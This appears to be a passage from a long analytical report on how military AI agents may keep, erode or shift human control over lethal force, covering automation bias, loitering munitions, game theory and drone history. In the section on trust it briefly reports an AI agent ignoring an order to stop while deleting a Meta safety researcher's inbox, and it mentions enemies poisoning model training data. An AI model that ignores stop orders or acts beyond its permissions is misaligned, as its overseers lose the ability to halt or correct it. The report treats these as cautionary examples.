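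Of these categories, only the oversight barrier directly concerns who approves force, although testing and training help that person decide well. A shortage of batteries, for example, delays a drone but does not give anyone more power to refuse its targets. Steckler considers human approval a binding constraint in the near term, but says this could change in a much larger and faster war in which service members were mostly out of the line of fire.

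### Whether delay protects control

Slow adoption gives a service time to learn where an AI agent fails, but the service may not use that time. Officers could discover a planning agent's faults over three years of exercises, but not if the agent is held up in contracting for those years. The Pentagon has meanwhile weakened its testing office, one of the institutions that could make use of the delay. In May 2025 it ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the office's staff and 80 per cent to its budget, according to Steckler.

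The delay is also shortest for the software most likely to affect approval. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that the language model Claude had raised it to 5,000. The military can buy that software without waiting for a new factory. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, notes that the defense secretary has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed" while Congress moves more slowly.

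Trust may also change over a system's life. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that over-reliance and excessive caution can occur at different stages, and that early enthusiasm often exceeds performance. Waiting could protect a service from that enthusiasm, but an agent that performs well for ten years may leave its supervisors badly prepared for its first serious mistake. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. On this evidence, delay alone mostly postpones the problem, but it preserves control when the service uses the time to train people who can still catch errors.

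### Predictability against a faster enemy

Wanting predictable weapons does not always lead commanders to require human approval. An automatic gun that fires at incoming drones may behave more predictably than a frightened crew, and it could be useless if it had to wait for permission. JURIST reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Steckler, who wants people to keep authority over force, accepts full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as intercepting a missile headed for a city.

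The preference for predictability therefore probably restrains general-purpose agents more than narrow weapons. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article, explains that operators can in principle check whether software has identified an enemy vehicle correctly and retrain it if it hasn't. They can't verify a language model's campaign plan in the same way, because there may be no single right answer. A cautious commander could reasonably supervise a planning agent closely while letting a gun fire by itself.

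Urgency has made Ukraine more willing to accept risk. The country has cut testing and approval for some uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using equipment that fails. Yet Ukraine also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which Steckler attributes partly to people still outperforming the available autonomous systems. This supports the optimistic forecast for now, but better software could end people's advantage.

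Services might also keep human judgment but change when it occurs. A 2026 monograph from US Army War College Press urges the Pentagon to define judgment across the whole engagement process instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activation. This approach fits the wording of Directive 3000.09 and makes sense for a missile that flies for a few minutes. But if a weapon searches for hours, even a commander's careful decision before launch may no longer suit the situation when the weapon attacks.

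### Evidence that would count against the view

The view would be hard to defend if services stopped requiring human approval for attacks that left plenty of time to decide, such as a planned strike on a bridge. Dropping that requirement for missile defence would be weaker evidence against it, since even officers who favour human judgment accept some autonomy there.

The work of targeting staffs is another test of the view that armed services will keep humans in control. At a September 2026 hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A rising number of targets would not prove them right, because better tools can also speed up checking. But if officers caught fewer planted errors as the pace increased, and the service kept the pace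 anyway, that would be strong evidence against the view.

Officers' careers would provide evidence more slowly. Other captains would notice if a captain who delayed an AI update lost a promotion, or if an investigation into a wrongful strike blamed the software and found no officer responsible.

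## The view that adoption will weaken human control

People who expect AI agents to weaken human control argue that it can shrink without any general or minister deciding that it should. They point to four pressures, which come largely from outside an officer's own service, so she may lose the final say over every attack even if she wants to keep it. Engagements become too fast to supervise, and agents produce more proposals than a staff can examine. When an enemy jams radio links, weapons that need no operator have an advantage. Each force also loosens its limits because it expects its rivals to do the same.

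### Speed, volume and lost links

Designers began automating air defence in the 1960s, when low-flying anti-ship missiles left crews too little time to react. Ingvild Bode's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) describes how automation changed the operator's job. In the French Crotale system, the software detects and tracks targets, and the operator has a limited time to override its choice of sensor. In an interview for Ruigrok's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (2026), Bode says that some supervisors have as little as ten seconds to decide, which is hardly enough to verify a target independently.

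ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* proposes a minimum of five seconds, based on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. According to ARI, drivers with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and understanding keeps improving until about seven. Five seconds is probably too short for the brigade's fires officer to do more than a simple check, because the officer has to judge whether an object is a rocket launcher and who is standing near it, while a driver mainly has to see where the road and the other cars are.

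Volume is a different problem, because more staff could solve it. If each target needed ten minutes of checking, the 5,000 targets a day cited earlier from an intelligence official would take 833 hours, or just over a hundred analysts on eight-hour shifts. A service could assign them, but saving staff is often a reason for buying the software. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) notes that Japan and the United Kingdom, which struggle to recruit, see AI as a possible way to cover the shortage. A service is more likely to have the same few people spend less time on each target, and people under stress defer more readily to automated advice.

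A remotely operated drone depends on a radio link that an enemy can attack. It has to send what it sees to a person and wait for a decision. Bode and Huelss (2018) point out in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that this exchange slows the weapon and exposes it to interference. A drone that can finish an attack alone avoids both problems. Bode cites press reports that Ukrainian loitering munitions, which hover over an area until they find a target, have attacked without human approval in the last stage of flight.

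How much control the pilot loses depends on when the link fails. If she had already chosen the vehicle, she loses only the chance to call off the attack. If the drone is still searching, nobody chooses the particular target. The anti-personnel models that Bode examined can fly for fifteen minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

Most loitering munitions also appear to have a latent ability to attack without approval, even when the manufacturer says an operator is in or on the loop. Before the dispute over the Kargu-2's use in Libya, its maker advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Bode suspects that a force with an autonomous mode may eventually use it.

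### Trust without supervision

In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), a March analysis for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre forecasts that speed, volume and rivalry will together weaken human supervision. Massive drone swarms would shift faster than people can respond, so defenders would use more autonomy themselves. As people hand over more tasks, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, they could no longer supervise everything the software does and would be "forced to trust" it.

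Scharre thinks trust in AI agents would sometimes be misplaced. A language model might give analysts only the evidence that confirms what they already believe about an enemy. The enemy could poison a model's training data or plant false information for it to find. An agent may also ignore an order to stop, as one did while rapidly deleting the inbox of a safety researcher at Meta. A similar failure in the brigade would leave the drone operator unable to abort.

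CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) uses the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which people can no longer keep up. Scharre nevertheless wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and blames the delay on bureaucracy, slow procurement and military culture rather than ethical rules. He expects the transformation to take decades.

This is a forecast, and Scharre does not measure how far supervision has already declined. It is more convincing for swarms than for headquarters work, where a planner who distrusts an agent's draft can often spend another hour on it if the commander allows.

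### The technical case for regulation

Machine learning gives more specific reasons for distrust. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing rules suit older automatic weapons better than weapons built on modern AI models. These models can be brittle, meaning their performance drops sharply in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a service might train a targeting model on many landscapes but test and tune it only in temperate Europe. The tuning could make the model worse in the tropics, even though its training covered them. Engineers might miss the problem because they can't fully inspect how the model reaches its answers. Its performance may also drift after deployment.

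The paper proposes extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning with these risks, if the learned part contributes to decisions about lethal force, even only by giving advice. This applies whether or not a person approves the result. The brigade's planning agent would probably be covered if its plans guide attacks, although Directive 3000.09, on a plain reading, leaves it out. Israel's Harpy, which simply homes in on radar signals, would not be covered. The paper also criticizes the directive for not defining how large a model update must be to require a new review.

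Its five policy proposals would:

- ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions;
- create international testing standards, which a voluntary group of states would keep revising;
- ban AI systems that issue battlefield commands to soldiers;
- clarify when civilian AI infrastructure becomes a lawful military target;
- set boundaries between civilian and military AI research.

None of these requires a person to approve every attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reject using one form of oversight for all weapons, partly because a person in the loop may defer to a bad recommendation. The paper reports no new weapons tests, and many of its examples are hypothetical. Its case for testing is still strong, because a service that has never tried a model in the tropics doesn't know whether it works there.

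### The race as a two-player game

The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed* says human review may be both a safeguard and a "structural disadvantage" when only one side fights at machine speed. ARI also accepts that its own five-second minimum would put US forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia had no such minimum.

A simple game shows when this pressure should outweigh restraint. Two hostile states each decide whether to keep requiring human approval for one kind of attack, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state, where higher is better. The other state's payoffs are the same.

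| The state's choice | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 6 | 0 |
| Drop it, with weapons that never fail | 8 | 4 |
| Drop it, with failures that cost 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Drop it, with failures that cost 5 | 3 | −1 |

If weapons never fail, a state does better by dropping human approval whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival keeps approval, and 4 instead of 0 if the rival drops it. Both states therefore drop approval and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an unenforced promise of restraint is unstable because each side gains by breaking it.

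If failures, such as friendly fire or an attack that widens the war, reduce a state's payoff by 3 on average, keeping approval becomes the better response to a rival that keeps it, by 6 to 5. Dropping it is still the better response to a rival that drops it, by 1 to 0. Restraint and the race are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps approval, the expected payoff is 6*p* from keeping it and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, from dropping it. Keeping approval is therefore better when *p* is greater than one half. A state that wrongly puts this probability at 40 per cent will drop approval, even though both states would prefer that both keep it.

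If the loss from failures is 5, a state does better by keeping approval even when its rival drops it. More generally, restraint is unstable when the loss is below 2, depends on what each state expects the other to do when the loss is between 2 and 4, and is the best choice whatever the rival does when the loss is above 4. This complicates the technical case, because better testing should make weapons fail less often, which makes dropping approval more tempting.

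Restraint can last even with perfect weapons if the states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each state can see what the other did and would respond to a breach by permanently dropping human approval. A state that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so restraint holds if each state values each round at least half as much as the one before. These conditions would be hard to meet in a war. A state may be unable to see whether its rival's software has switched off an approval step, and a government fighting for survival may care little about later rounds.

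Another assumption of the game is that waiting for approval loses engagements. That is plausible for missile defence but not for a planned strike on a bridge. Dropping approval for such a strike would gain almost nothing, so even a small risk of failure would be reason enough to keep it. The race argument is therefore much weaker for planned attacks, unless leaders overestimate the value of speed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that they might, because policymakers who are unsure what AI weapons can do may overestimate them for fear of investing too little.

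### How practice sets the norm

Bode and Huelss offer a reason why weakened control might last. Research on international norms has concentrated on what they call fundamental norms, such as human rights, which states and campaigners debate in public. They add procedural norms, which are an organization's own ideas of the proper and efficient way to do a job. If crews always have ten seconds to approve a target, ten seconds comes to seem normal, instructors teach it, and other forces copy it. By the time diplomats ask how much control is enough, armed services have already been working with an answer for years.

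The main evidence comes from air defence. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 systems and studied several accidents in detail. They concluded that operators had gone from active control to passive supervision, and that states had tacitly accepted this smaller role. Bode later extended the argument to loitering munitions and targeting software. In her account, the resulting norm grew unintentionally out of decades of separate decisions about design and use.

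Jason Highley, a US Navy commander, disputes this view in an Air University Press review of Bode and Huelss's 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. He objects that the book examines five failures in air defence and ignores the far more numerous successes. He also says that Aegis, the Navy's ship defence system, fights in automatic mode exactly as people have told it to, that they can turn that mode off at any time, and that the crew can find out afterwards why it acted as it did.

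Highley is right about the choice of cases, because studying only failures can't show how common failure is. But his defence of Aegis doesn't easily apply to newer systems, because he himself contrasts Aegis's clear records with the "black box" of machine learning.

Many governments have not accepted current practice as the standard. In 2017, Bode and Huelss counted 22 countries that wanted a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported much wider support for binding rules, though such rules need not amount to a ban. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), US and Russian opposition still kept that month's UN conference from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Public debate has kept the question open, but it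 has not yet bound the US or Russia, two of the states whose practice matters most.

### Unreliable weapons and fallible people

Armed forces have a selfish reason to supervise their weapons, because they are hurt when those weapons fail. CNAS recounts that after the Patriot air defence system shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Bode and Huelss themselves acknowledge that armed services are organized around control, and that the US military cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after investing heavily in them.

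In the game, this reply amounts to a claim that failures carry a heavy penalty. It works best when the penalty falls on the user. The death of a friendly pilot leads to an inquiry, but a force that kills a misidentified family in enemy territory may face few consequences and may never learn of the mistake.

People also make terrible mistakes, as Ramos and his platoon did in Afghanistan. Highley sees human failure as a root cause of every air defence case in the book, and suggests that autonomy might have reduced the harm. Less human involvement would not necessarily cause more wrongful deaths, and with some weapons it could cause fewer. Only error rates under realistic conditions could settle this for a particular weapon. Those rates would have to account for repeated errors, because a faulty model may misread the same kind of vehicle in every brigade, unlike a tired sergeant who misreads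 one video.

Even a favourable result would not show that anyone could still refuse an attack. Bode also warns of a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone blamed for a decision they had little power to change.

### What would count against the view

Supporters of this view expect human approval to survive as a formality, so a written rule that still required it would be weak evidence against them. Stronger evidence would come from a service that doubled its number of targets, hired enough reviewers to match, and found that they still caught planted errors as often as before. A long war in which forces left their drones' autonomous modes off despite heavy jamming would undermine the argument about lost links.

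The race argument would look weaker if a state kept human approval for fast engagements after learning that its enemy had dropped it. The hardest case for Bode and Huelss to explain would be a state that withdrew or slowed down an effective weapon because its operators had too little time to judge. Bode and Watts found that problems with air defence had led to some tactical changes, but not to a broader rethinking of automation.

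## The view that control will move to other people

On a third view, delegating a decision to a machine gives it to the people who configured the machine. The fires officer with twenty seconds for each target has lost most of his say, but the people who set up the software that ranks his list have gained some. They gave the brigade's agent its goal, chose the data it learned from, and set the confidence level required for it to nominate an object as a target. They also decided what it may do without approval. These people influence every later strike, and they may influence far more strikes than any single operator did, because every brigade can use the same settings.

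This argument does not assume that the enemy is fast or that officers are careless. Unlike the weakening view, it also implies that after a wrongful strike, an investigator should be able to find a person whose different choice would have prevented it. Machine learning is the difficulty for this prediction, because a trained model can behave in ways that nobody chose.

### Designers and testers

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that as people become too slow to react during an attack, responsibility "shifts upstream" to the rules, limits and authorizations they set beforehand. A commander who lets a weapon attack certain kinds of target within set limits remains responsible for those attacks. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) similarly describes a hierarchy of control and a chain of decisions that lead up to a weapon's deployment.

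An engineer who sets an agent's probability threshold also decides how to weigh one kind of mistake against another. Suppose the engineer has the brigade's agent nominate an object as a rocket launcher whenever the estimated probability is at least 80 per cent. Let *W* be the harm of nominating a civilian lorry by mistake, *M* the harm of missing a real launcher, and *p* the probability that the object is a launcher. Nominating it makes sense when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*. At the threshold the two are equal, so *W*/*M* = *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 4 when *p* is 0.8. The engineer has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a mistaken nomination is four times as bad as a missed launcher. At 90 per cent it would be nine times as bad. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, this is judgment rather than prediction, and the intelligence sergeant used to make it case by case.

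Testers share this power because they decide which error rate is good enough. Operators may still keep much of their control. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security. But software on each drone could identify and prioritize targets, and could keep the drone flying after it lost its radio link.

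### Headquarters and small units

Control can also move up or down the chain of command. Western armies favour mission command, in which commanders give subordinates an aim and let them choose the method. NATO's definition calls for "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the practice to nineteenth-century Prussia, where distance and speed had made it impossible for one general to direct a whole battle. AI might make that possible again, or at least tempt generals to try. The article warns that a seemingly complete picture of the battlefield could lead senior officers to micromanage, and the French Army has already found that centralizing digital tools can discourage subordinates' initiative.

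In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, sees the same risk in how the Pentagon buys AI. Nichols argues that commercial models running in distant data centres favour headquarters, because a unit loses its agents when the enemy cuts the connection, and wants units to control smaller models of their own. Nichols's practical experience comes partly from running dozens of agents on home computers as a hobby, which Nichols admits is a long way from combat.

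Part of the case for small units is that they are more likely to survive. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* quotes a US Army general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", since large headquarters make large targets. AI could make headquarters smaller. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) says headquarters have grown so much that they threaten mission command, and suggests using agents for routine staff work.

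In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) go further and imagine an infantry company in 2028. Its commander picks the ground to hold, algorithms propose where to engage the enemy, and platoon leaders refine the proposals. Eventually a soldier might brief a swarm of drones much as a commander briefs a lieutenant, by stating the objective, its purpose and any limits. This would work only if the algorithm had enough context in common with the soldier. Officers build that context through years of education and exercises, and Jensen and Kwon want the Army to start recording it as data.

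The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. A division can fix the target list and thresholds for all its brigades and then leave their drones to act alone. A drone cut off by jamming acts far from headquarters but still follows the settings headquarters chose. Unlike a lieutenant under mission command, it can't abandon the plan when the situation changes. Jamming could therefore shift the action to small units while the choices remain with headquarters. An agent with wide freedom to interpret its orders would be closer to the lieutenant, but harder for its supervisors to predict.

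Selecting information is a less visible way to gain influence. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* suggests showing decision-makers only selected information, because too much makes their decisions worse. This may well help an overloaded colonel, and she would keep all her formal authority, but whoever writes the selection rules would decide which doubts she hears about.

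### Civilian leaders

In the United States, some decisions about drones are moving from the services towards the defense secretary. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered the department to create a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems in July 2026. The team planning his Autonomous Warfare Command also reports directly to him. According to Vincent, it is aiming for a four-star headquarters with an initial capability by October 2027. Its November memo set a deadline of 4 December for directing the services on career fields in robotics. According to the memo, the secretary could delegate his existing authorities if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation.

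So far these changes concern organization, purchasing and careers, and they give Hegseth no new say over individual strikes. He would gain an indirect say if his office began to choose the software's default permissions. The career changes could matter more in the long run if Rosen is right about promotion.

### Private firms and the competence–control trade-off

A supplier can influence military decisions without a place in the chain of command. Wei and Shu (2026) list five ways in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. A company can build refusals into its model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or keep the records that would explain an output. Staff may also get used to a product's limits and start planning around them. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often any of this happens, but the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed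 that a supplier's restrictions can become a serious political matter.

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) explains why governments struggle with such firms. A state needs private experts because they know more than its own officials. It also wants to prevent "shirking" (poor effort) and "slippage" (developing or using technology in ways the state doesn't want). But strict control makes experts less useful because it takes away some of the independence that made them good. Policymakers can't maximize both competence and control, so each arrangement leaves them dissatisfied and they eventually try another.

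How much control a state exerts over firms depends on two factors. Rapid technological change favours giving firms more freedom, because officials can't keep up. Strong geopolitical competition favours control, because the stakes are higher and firms may want to sell to rivals. Control can take four forms, since a state can command firms or win their cooperation, and can do either by building its own capacity or by writing rules. The table shows how Johansen and Kruck apply this framework to US autonomous weapons.

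| Period | Technological change | Geopolitical competition | Main form of control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Moderate | Moderate | Collaborative capacity-building, in which state and firms pool expertise | Joint research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| 2000s to mid-2010s | Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation, with voluntary codes and little enforcement | DARPA's prize contests for driverless vehicles |
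| Mid to late 2010s | Moderate | Strong | Centralized capacity-building inside the state | The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in 2018 |
| Early 2020s | Strong | Strong | Hard regulation, with binding rules and sanctions | A vetted list of drones and a ban on exporting AI chips to China |

Disappointing programmes helped drive the changes. During the period of soft regulation, the Army treated Boeing almost as a partner in Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon struggled to oversee the work, and the Army cancelled the programme. The Navy then tried to direct the design of a carrier-based combat drone more closely, but changed its requirements so often that it ended up with a drone for refuelling other aircraft.

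Johansen and Kruck measure geopolitical competition partly by military spending. The United States outspent China about thirteen to one in the 1990s, seven to one in 2010 and less than four to one by 2015. They measure technological change by patents and computing power, along with policymakers' perceptions. They argue that party politics explains the pattern less well. Soft regulation continued from George W. Bush to Barack Obama, capacity-building inside the state peaked under Donald Trump, and hard regulation came under Joe Biden.

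The trade-off is more convincing than the exact match between periods and forms of control. Four periods in one country are few observations, and some of the classifications are debatable. The late 2010s, which Johansen and Kruck class as moderate, included AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol and the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They also place Directive 3000.09 in the period of centralized capacity-building, although it dates from 2012 and consists of rules. Their theory is about control over innovation, which differs from operators' control, and a government could control a supplier tightly while its own operators controlled very little.

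Both drivers have remained strong since the study, so the theory predicts more hard regulation, and the White House memorandum of June 2026 largely fits that prediction. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without government approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of at most a year. But agencies must also make the most advanced commercial models available "without delay", so the government still depends on private competence. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The power to stop a system therefore moves from companies back to the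 state, but officers must still be able to judge when to use it.

### When moved control is still control

Three conditions help distinguish control that has moved from control that has disappeared: the person who now makes the decision must know enough about the particular case, be able to refuse, and answer for the result. The first two come from the definition of human control. The third matters because someone who will never hear about a mistake has little reason to prevent it.

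The engineer who chose the 80 per cent threshold may have done so two years before a strike. She would have known how often the software confused launchers with lorries in test images, probably better than anyone in the brigade, but nothing about the clinic next door or the local farmers who drive long flatbed lorries. If those lorries are common, an object that the software scores at 80 per cent may be a launcher only half the time. Her threshold was meant to treat a mistaken nomination as four times as bad as a missed launcher. Nominating that object treats the two errors as equally bad, so the setting no longer reflects her judgment, even though nobody has changed it.

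She can't refuse this strike, though she could have refused to set the threshold so low. The nearest substitute for refusing the strike would be a rule, set in advance, that makes the software stop and ask a person whenever conditions differ from those in its tests. The rule would help only with differences the software can detect.

Programmers are unlikely to be held responsible for the result. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (Bo, 2024) examines whether they can be criminally responsible despite the gap in time and place between their work and the harm. The answer depends largely on whether they could foresee the risk and whether preventing it was part of their job. In a civilian case, after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, federal investigators found failings by both the safety driver and the company. Prosecutors charged the driver and dropped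 the criminal investigation of Uber.

War crimes law also sets a high bar. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) explains that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that the court has declined to extend this to people who merely accept a risk. An engineer who set a threshold carelessly would probably not meet that standard. The Jerusalem Post goes further, arguing that engineers cannot be criminally responsible for a system they handed over long ago. According to the Asser Institute, Bo thinks that civil liability, product liability or state responsibility may often suit such cases better. Those routes could make a company or a government pay, but the engineer, who influenced the strike without controlling it, might never be held liable.

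An officer at division headquarters who revises the target list the evening before an operation does much better. She has current maps, she can delete a category of targets, and her commander can relieve her if she is reckless, so control has moved to her without being lost. A defense secretary has ample authority and is politically accountable, but knows almost nothing about the individual target.

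The case is harder when different people meet different conditions, as when the engineer knows the error rates, the fires officer can refuse the strike and the commander answers for it. Filler accepts such a division, holding developers responsible for foreseeable design limits, operators for judgment in context and commanders for authorizing use. Filler compares this to the Navy, which relieves a captain after a negligent collision even if she was asleep at the time. But that captain had left officers on the bridge who could see the other ship and turn. If nobody involved in the strike can both recognize the mistake and stop it, punishing the commander holds someone answerable but doesn't give anyone control.

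Nichols notes that tasks pass down through a chain of agents but answerability does not, because an agent has no career to lose. The commander is left to answer for what the agents do. Detailed logs might identify the setting that caused an error, but Filler points out that tracing a decision does not make anyone answer for it. Filler would therefore deny the authority to delegate lethal action to any commander who can't explain when the system is unreliable. The person answerable for the system would then also know its limits, provided that services actually removed officers who failed the test.

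### Signs that control has not moved

A service could test the claim about designers in an exercise by giving several commanders the same software with different default settings. If the choice of targets depended much more on the commander than on the defaults, the designers would have gained little control. Inquiries into wrongful strikes could also undermine the view if they kept finding decisive settings that nobody remembered choosing, or errors in training that nobody could have foreseen. Control would then have disappeared, as the weakening view predicts, instead of moving to other people.

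Suppliers would seem to have less influence than this view claims if a force could replace one company's model with another's in a few weeks and carry on targeting as before. Johansen and Kruck say they would consider their theory falsified if the forms of control did not follow its two drivers, technology and rivalry. A lasting return to voluntary codes while both remained intense would therefore be strong evidence against it.

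## Whether rivalry between the services protects control: the record of drones

Drones are the closest American precedent for the AI agents that the services are buying now. In the early 1990s few senior officers wanted drones. Twenty years later the Air Force was keeping dozens in the air around the clock, and the Army, the Navy and the CIA had their own. These organizations competed over drones throughout, so the history of drones should show the effects of rivalry. Sapolsky and Cote would expect rivalry to speed adoption. It might also protect human control, since each rival has a reason to publicize the others' mistakes. The record supports the idea that rivalry speeds adoption better than the idea that it protects control.

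### Who wanted an aircraft without a pilot

Pilots ran the Air Force and had great influence in the Navy, and they had little to gain from aircraft that didn't need them. Robert Gates discovered this in 1992 as director of the CIA, when the Air Force declined to share the cost of developing a drone. Demand came from people who needed pictures and couldn't rely on pilots to provide them. Navy surface officers had been flying a small drone called Pioneer from battleships since 1986, to see where their shells landed without borrowing a plane from a carrier. In 1994 the CIA sent a larger drone, the GNAT-750, to watch the war in Bosnia. Its maker, General Atomics, went on to build the Predator, which could circle for a day and send back live video by satellite.

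A joint team flew the first Predators over Bosnia in 1995. The Air Force's chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, wanted the aircraft for his service. According to Richard Whittle's history *Predator* (2014), one of his reasons was that he expected the Army to mismanage it. Defense Secretary William Perry gave it to the Air Force in 1996. As theories of rivalry would predict, a service run by pilots took on a drone partly to keep it from the Army. But many of its pilots saw a posting to a Predator squadron as bad for their careers.

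The CIA's hunt for Osama bin Laden also gave the Air Force a reason to arm the Predator quickly. In the autumn of 2000 the agency flew unarmed Predators over Afghanistan, and one filmed a tall man in white whom analysts took to be bin Laden. General John Jumper of the Air Force had already asked for a version that could carry the Hellfire missile. A crew test-fired the first missile in February 2001.

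In *Air Force UAVs*, Thomas Ehrhard (2010) disputes the usual story that the Air Force was hostile to drones. Ehrhard calculates that intelligence agencies paid for more than 40 per cent of American drone development between 1960 and 2000, often through secret projects with the Air Force. On that account, money from outside the services did at least as much to advance drones as rivalry between the services did.

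### Gates and the growth in patrols

When Gates became defense secretary in December 2006, the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and ground commanders were asking for more video than they could get. In April 2008 he told officers at Maxwell Air Force Base that finding more surveillance aircraft had been "like pulling teeth", and he set up a task force to find them. In June he dismissed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff. The official reason was the service's careless handling of nuclear weapons, though both men had also clashed with him over how far to favour the current wars over future ones. The new chief, Norton Schwartz, had flown transport and special operations aircraft and was the first chief from outside the fighter and bomber communities.

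The Air Force measured its effort in combat air patrols. Each patrol kept one drone over an area day and night, which took about four aircraft. In 2006 the service had about a dozen patrols of Predators and their larger successor, the Reaper. The Pentagon's Quadrennial Defense Review of 2010 set targets of 50 by fiscal 2011 and 65 by fiscal 2015. The Air Force met both targets but wore out its crews, and in 2015 the Pentagon let it cut back to 60.

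Patrols had already roughly doubled between 2006 and Gates's speech, so he accelerated a change that the war had started. Rivalry is probably a better explanation of why the Air Force claimed the Predator than of why it eventually bought enough of them. Posen's account of civilian intervention fits the later purchases, and Jumper, who pushed for an armed version from inside the service, is a plausible example of the maverick in that account.

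The Air Force absorbed drones into its operations well before it treated flying them as a good path to becoming a general. In 2009 it trained more drone pilots than fighter and bomber pilots combined, and it began training people who would fly nothing else. Yet the GAO found in 2014 that drone pilots had been promoted at below-average rates on most promotion boards since 2006. Rosen would have expected this to cause trouble.

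### Two services with almost the same aircraft

In 2005 the Army ordered its own version of the Predator from General Atomics, which it later called the Gray Eagle. To stop the duplication, the Air Force's chief of staff, Michael Moseley, asked in March 2007 for his service to become the "executive agent" for all drones that flew above 3,500 feet, which would have put it in charge of buying them. Gordon England, the deputy defense secretary, refused that September and told the two services to combine their purchases. Two years later the GAO reported that the services were still running largely separate programmes.

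The results come close to a natural experiment, because the services ran two similar aircraft in very different ways. The Predator and the Gray Eagle look alike and carry the same missile, the Hellfire, although the Gray Eagle has a different engine and can carry four missiles to the Predator's two.

| | Air Force Predator | Army Gray Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the controls | A commissioned officer, usually a trained pilot | An enlisted soldier |
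| Usual location | A base in the United States, linked by satellite | The war zone, near the unit it supported |
| Method of flying | Stick and rudder pedals | Mouse and keyboard |
| Take-off and landing | By hand | Automatic |
| Main customer | The commander of all air operations in the region | An Army division or other ground force |

Much of this is cultural. The Air Force saw the drone as an aircraft and assigned pilots to fly it, while the Army saw it as a ground unit's equipment and used operators. The Air Force held to its view for a long time, and when it announced in 2015 that enlisted airmen would fly drones, it limited them to the unarmed Global Hawk.

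Air Force crews wrecked many Predators while landing, and the Army's automatic landing system showed that much of this was avoidable. The Air Force still took until the late 2010s to put automatic landing into service on the Reaper. If Moseley had won in 2007, there might have been no Army fleet to compare with the Air Force's.

Automating more of the flying did not reduce human control over force. In both services a person chose the target, a commander authorized the strike and an operator fired. On paper, an enlisted soldier using a mouse in the Army could refuse to fire as readily as a captain using a stick in the Air Force, though an enlisted soldier may find it harder than an officer would to argue with a major. The services differed more in who could ask for the drone. An Army division that owned its Gray Eagles no longer had to compete for a share of the Air Force's patrols, so some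 control over where armed drones went moved to ground commanders.

Landing accidents are also unusually easy for a rival service to exploit, because anyone can count the wrecks and each one costs the owner millions of dollars. When a missile kills the wrong people, the evidence is in a village that investigators may never visit, and the other services have little to gain from looking.

### Generals, lawyers and the CIA

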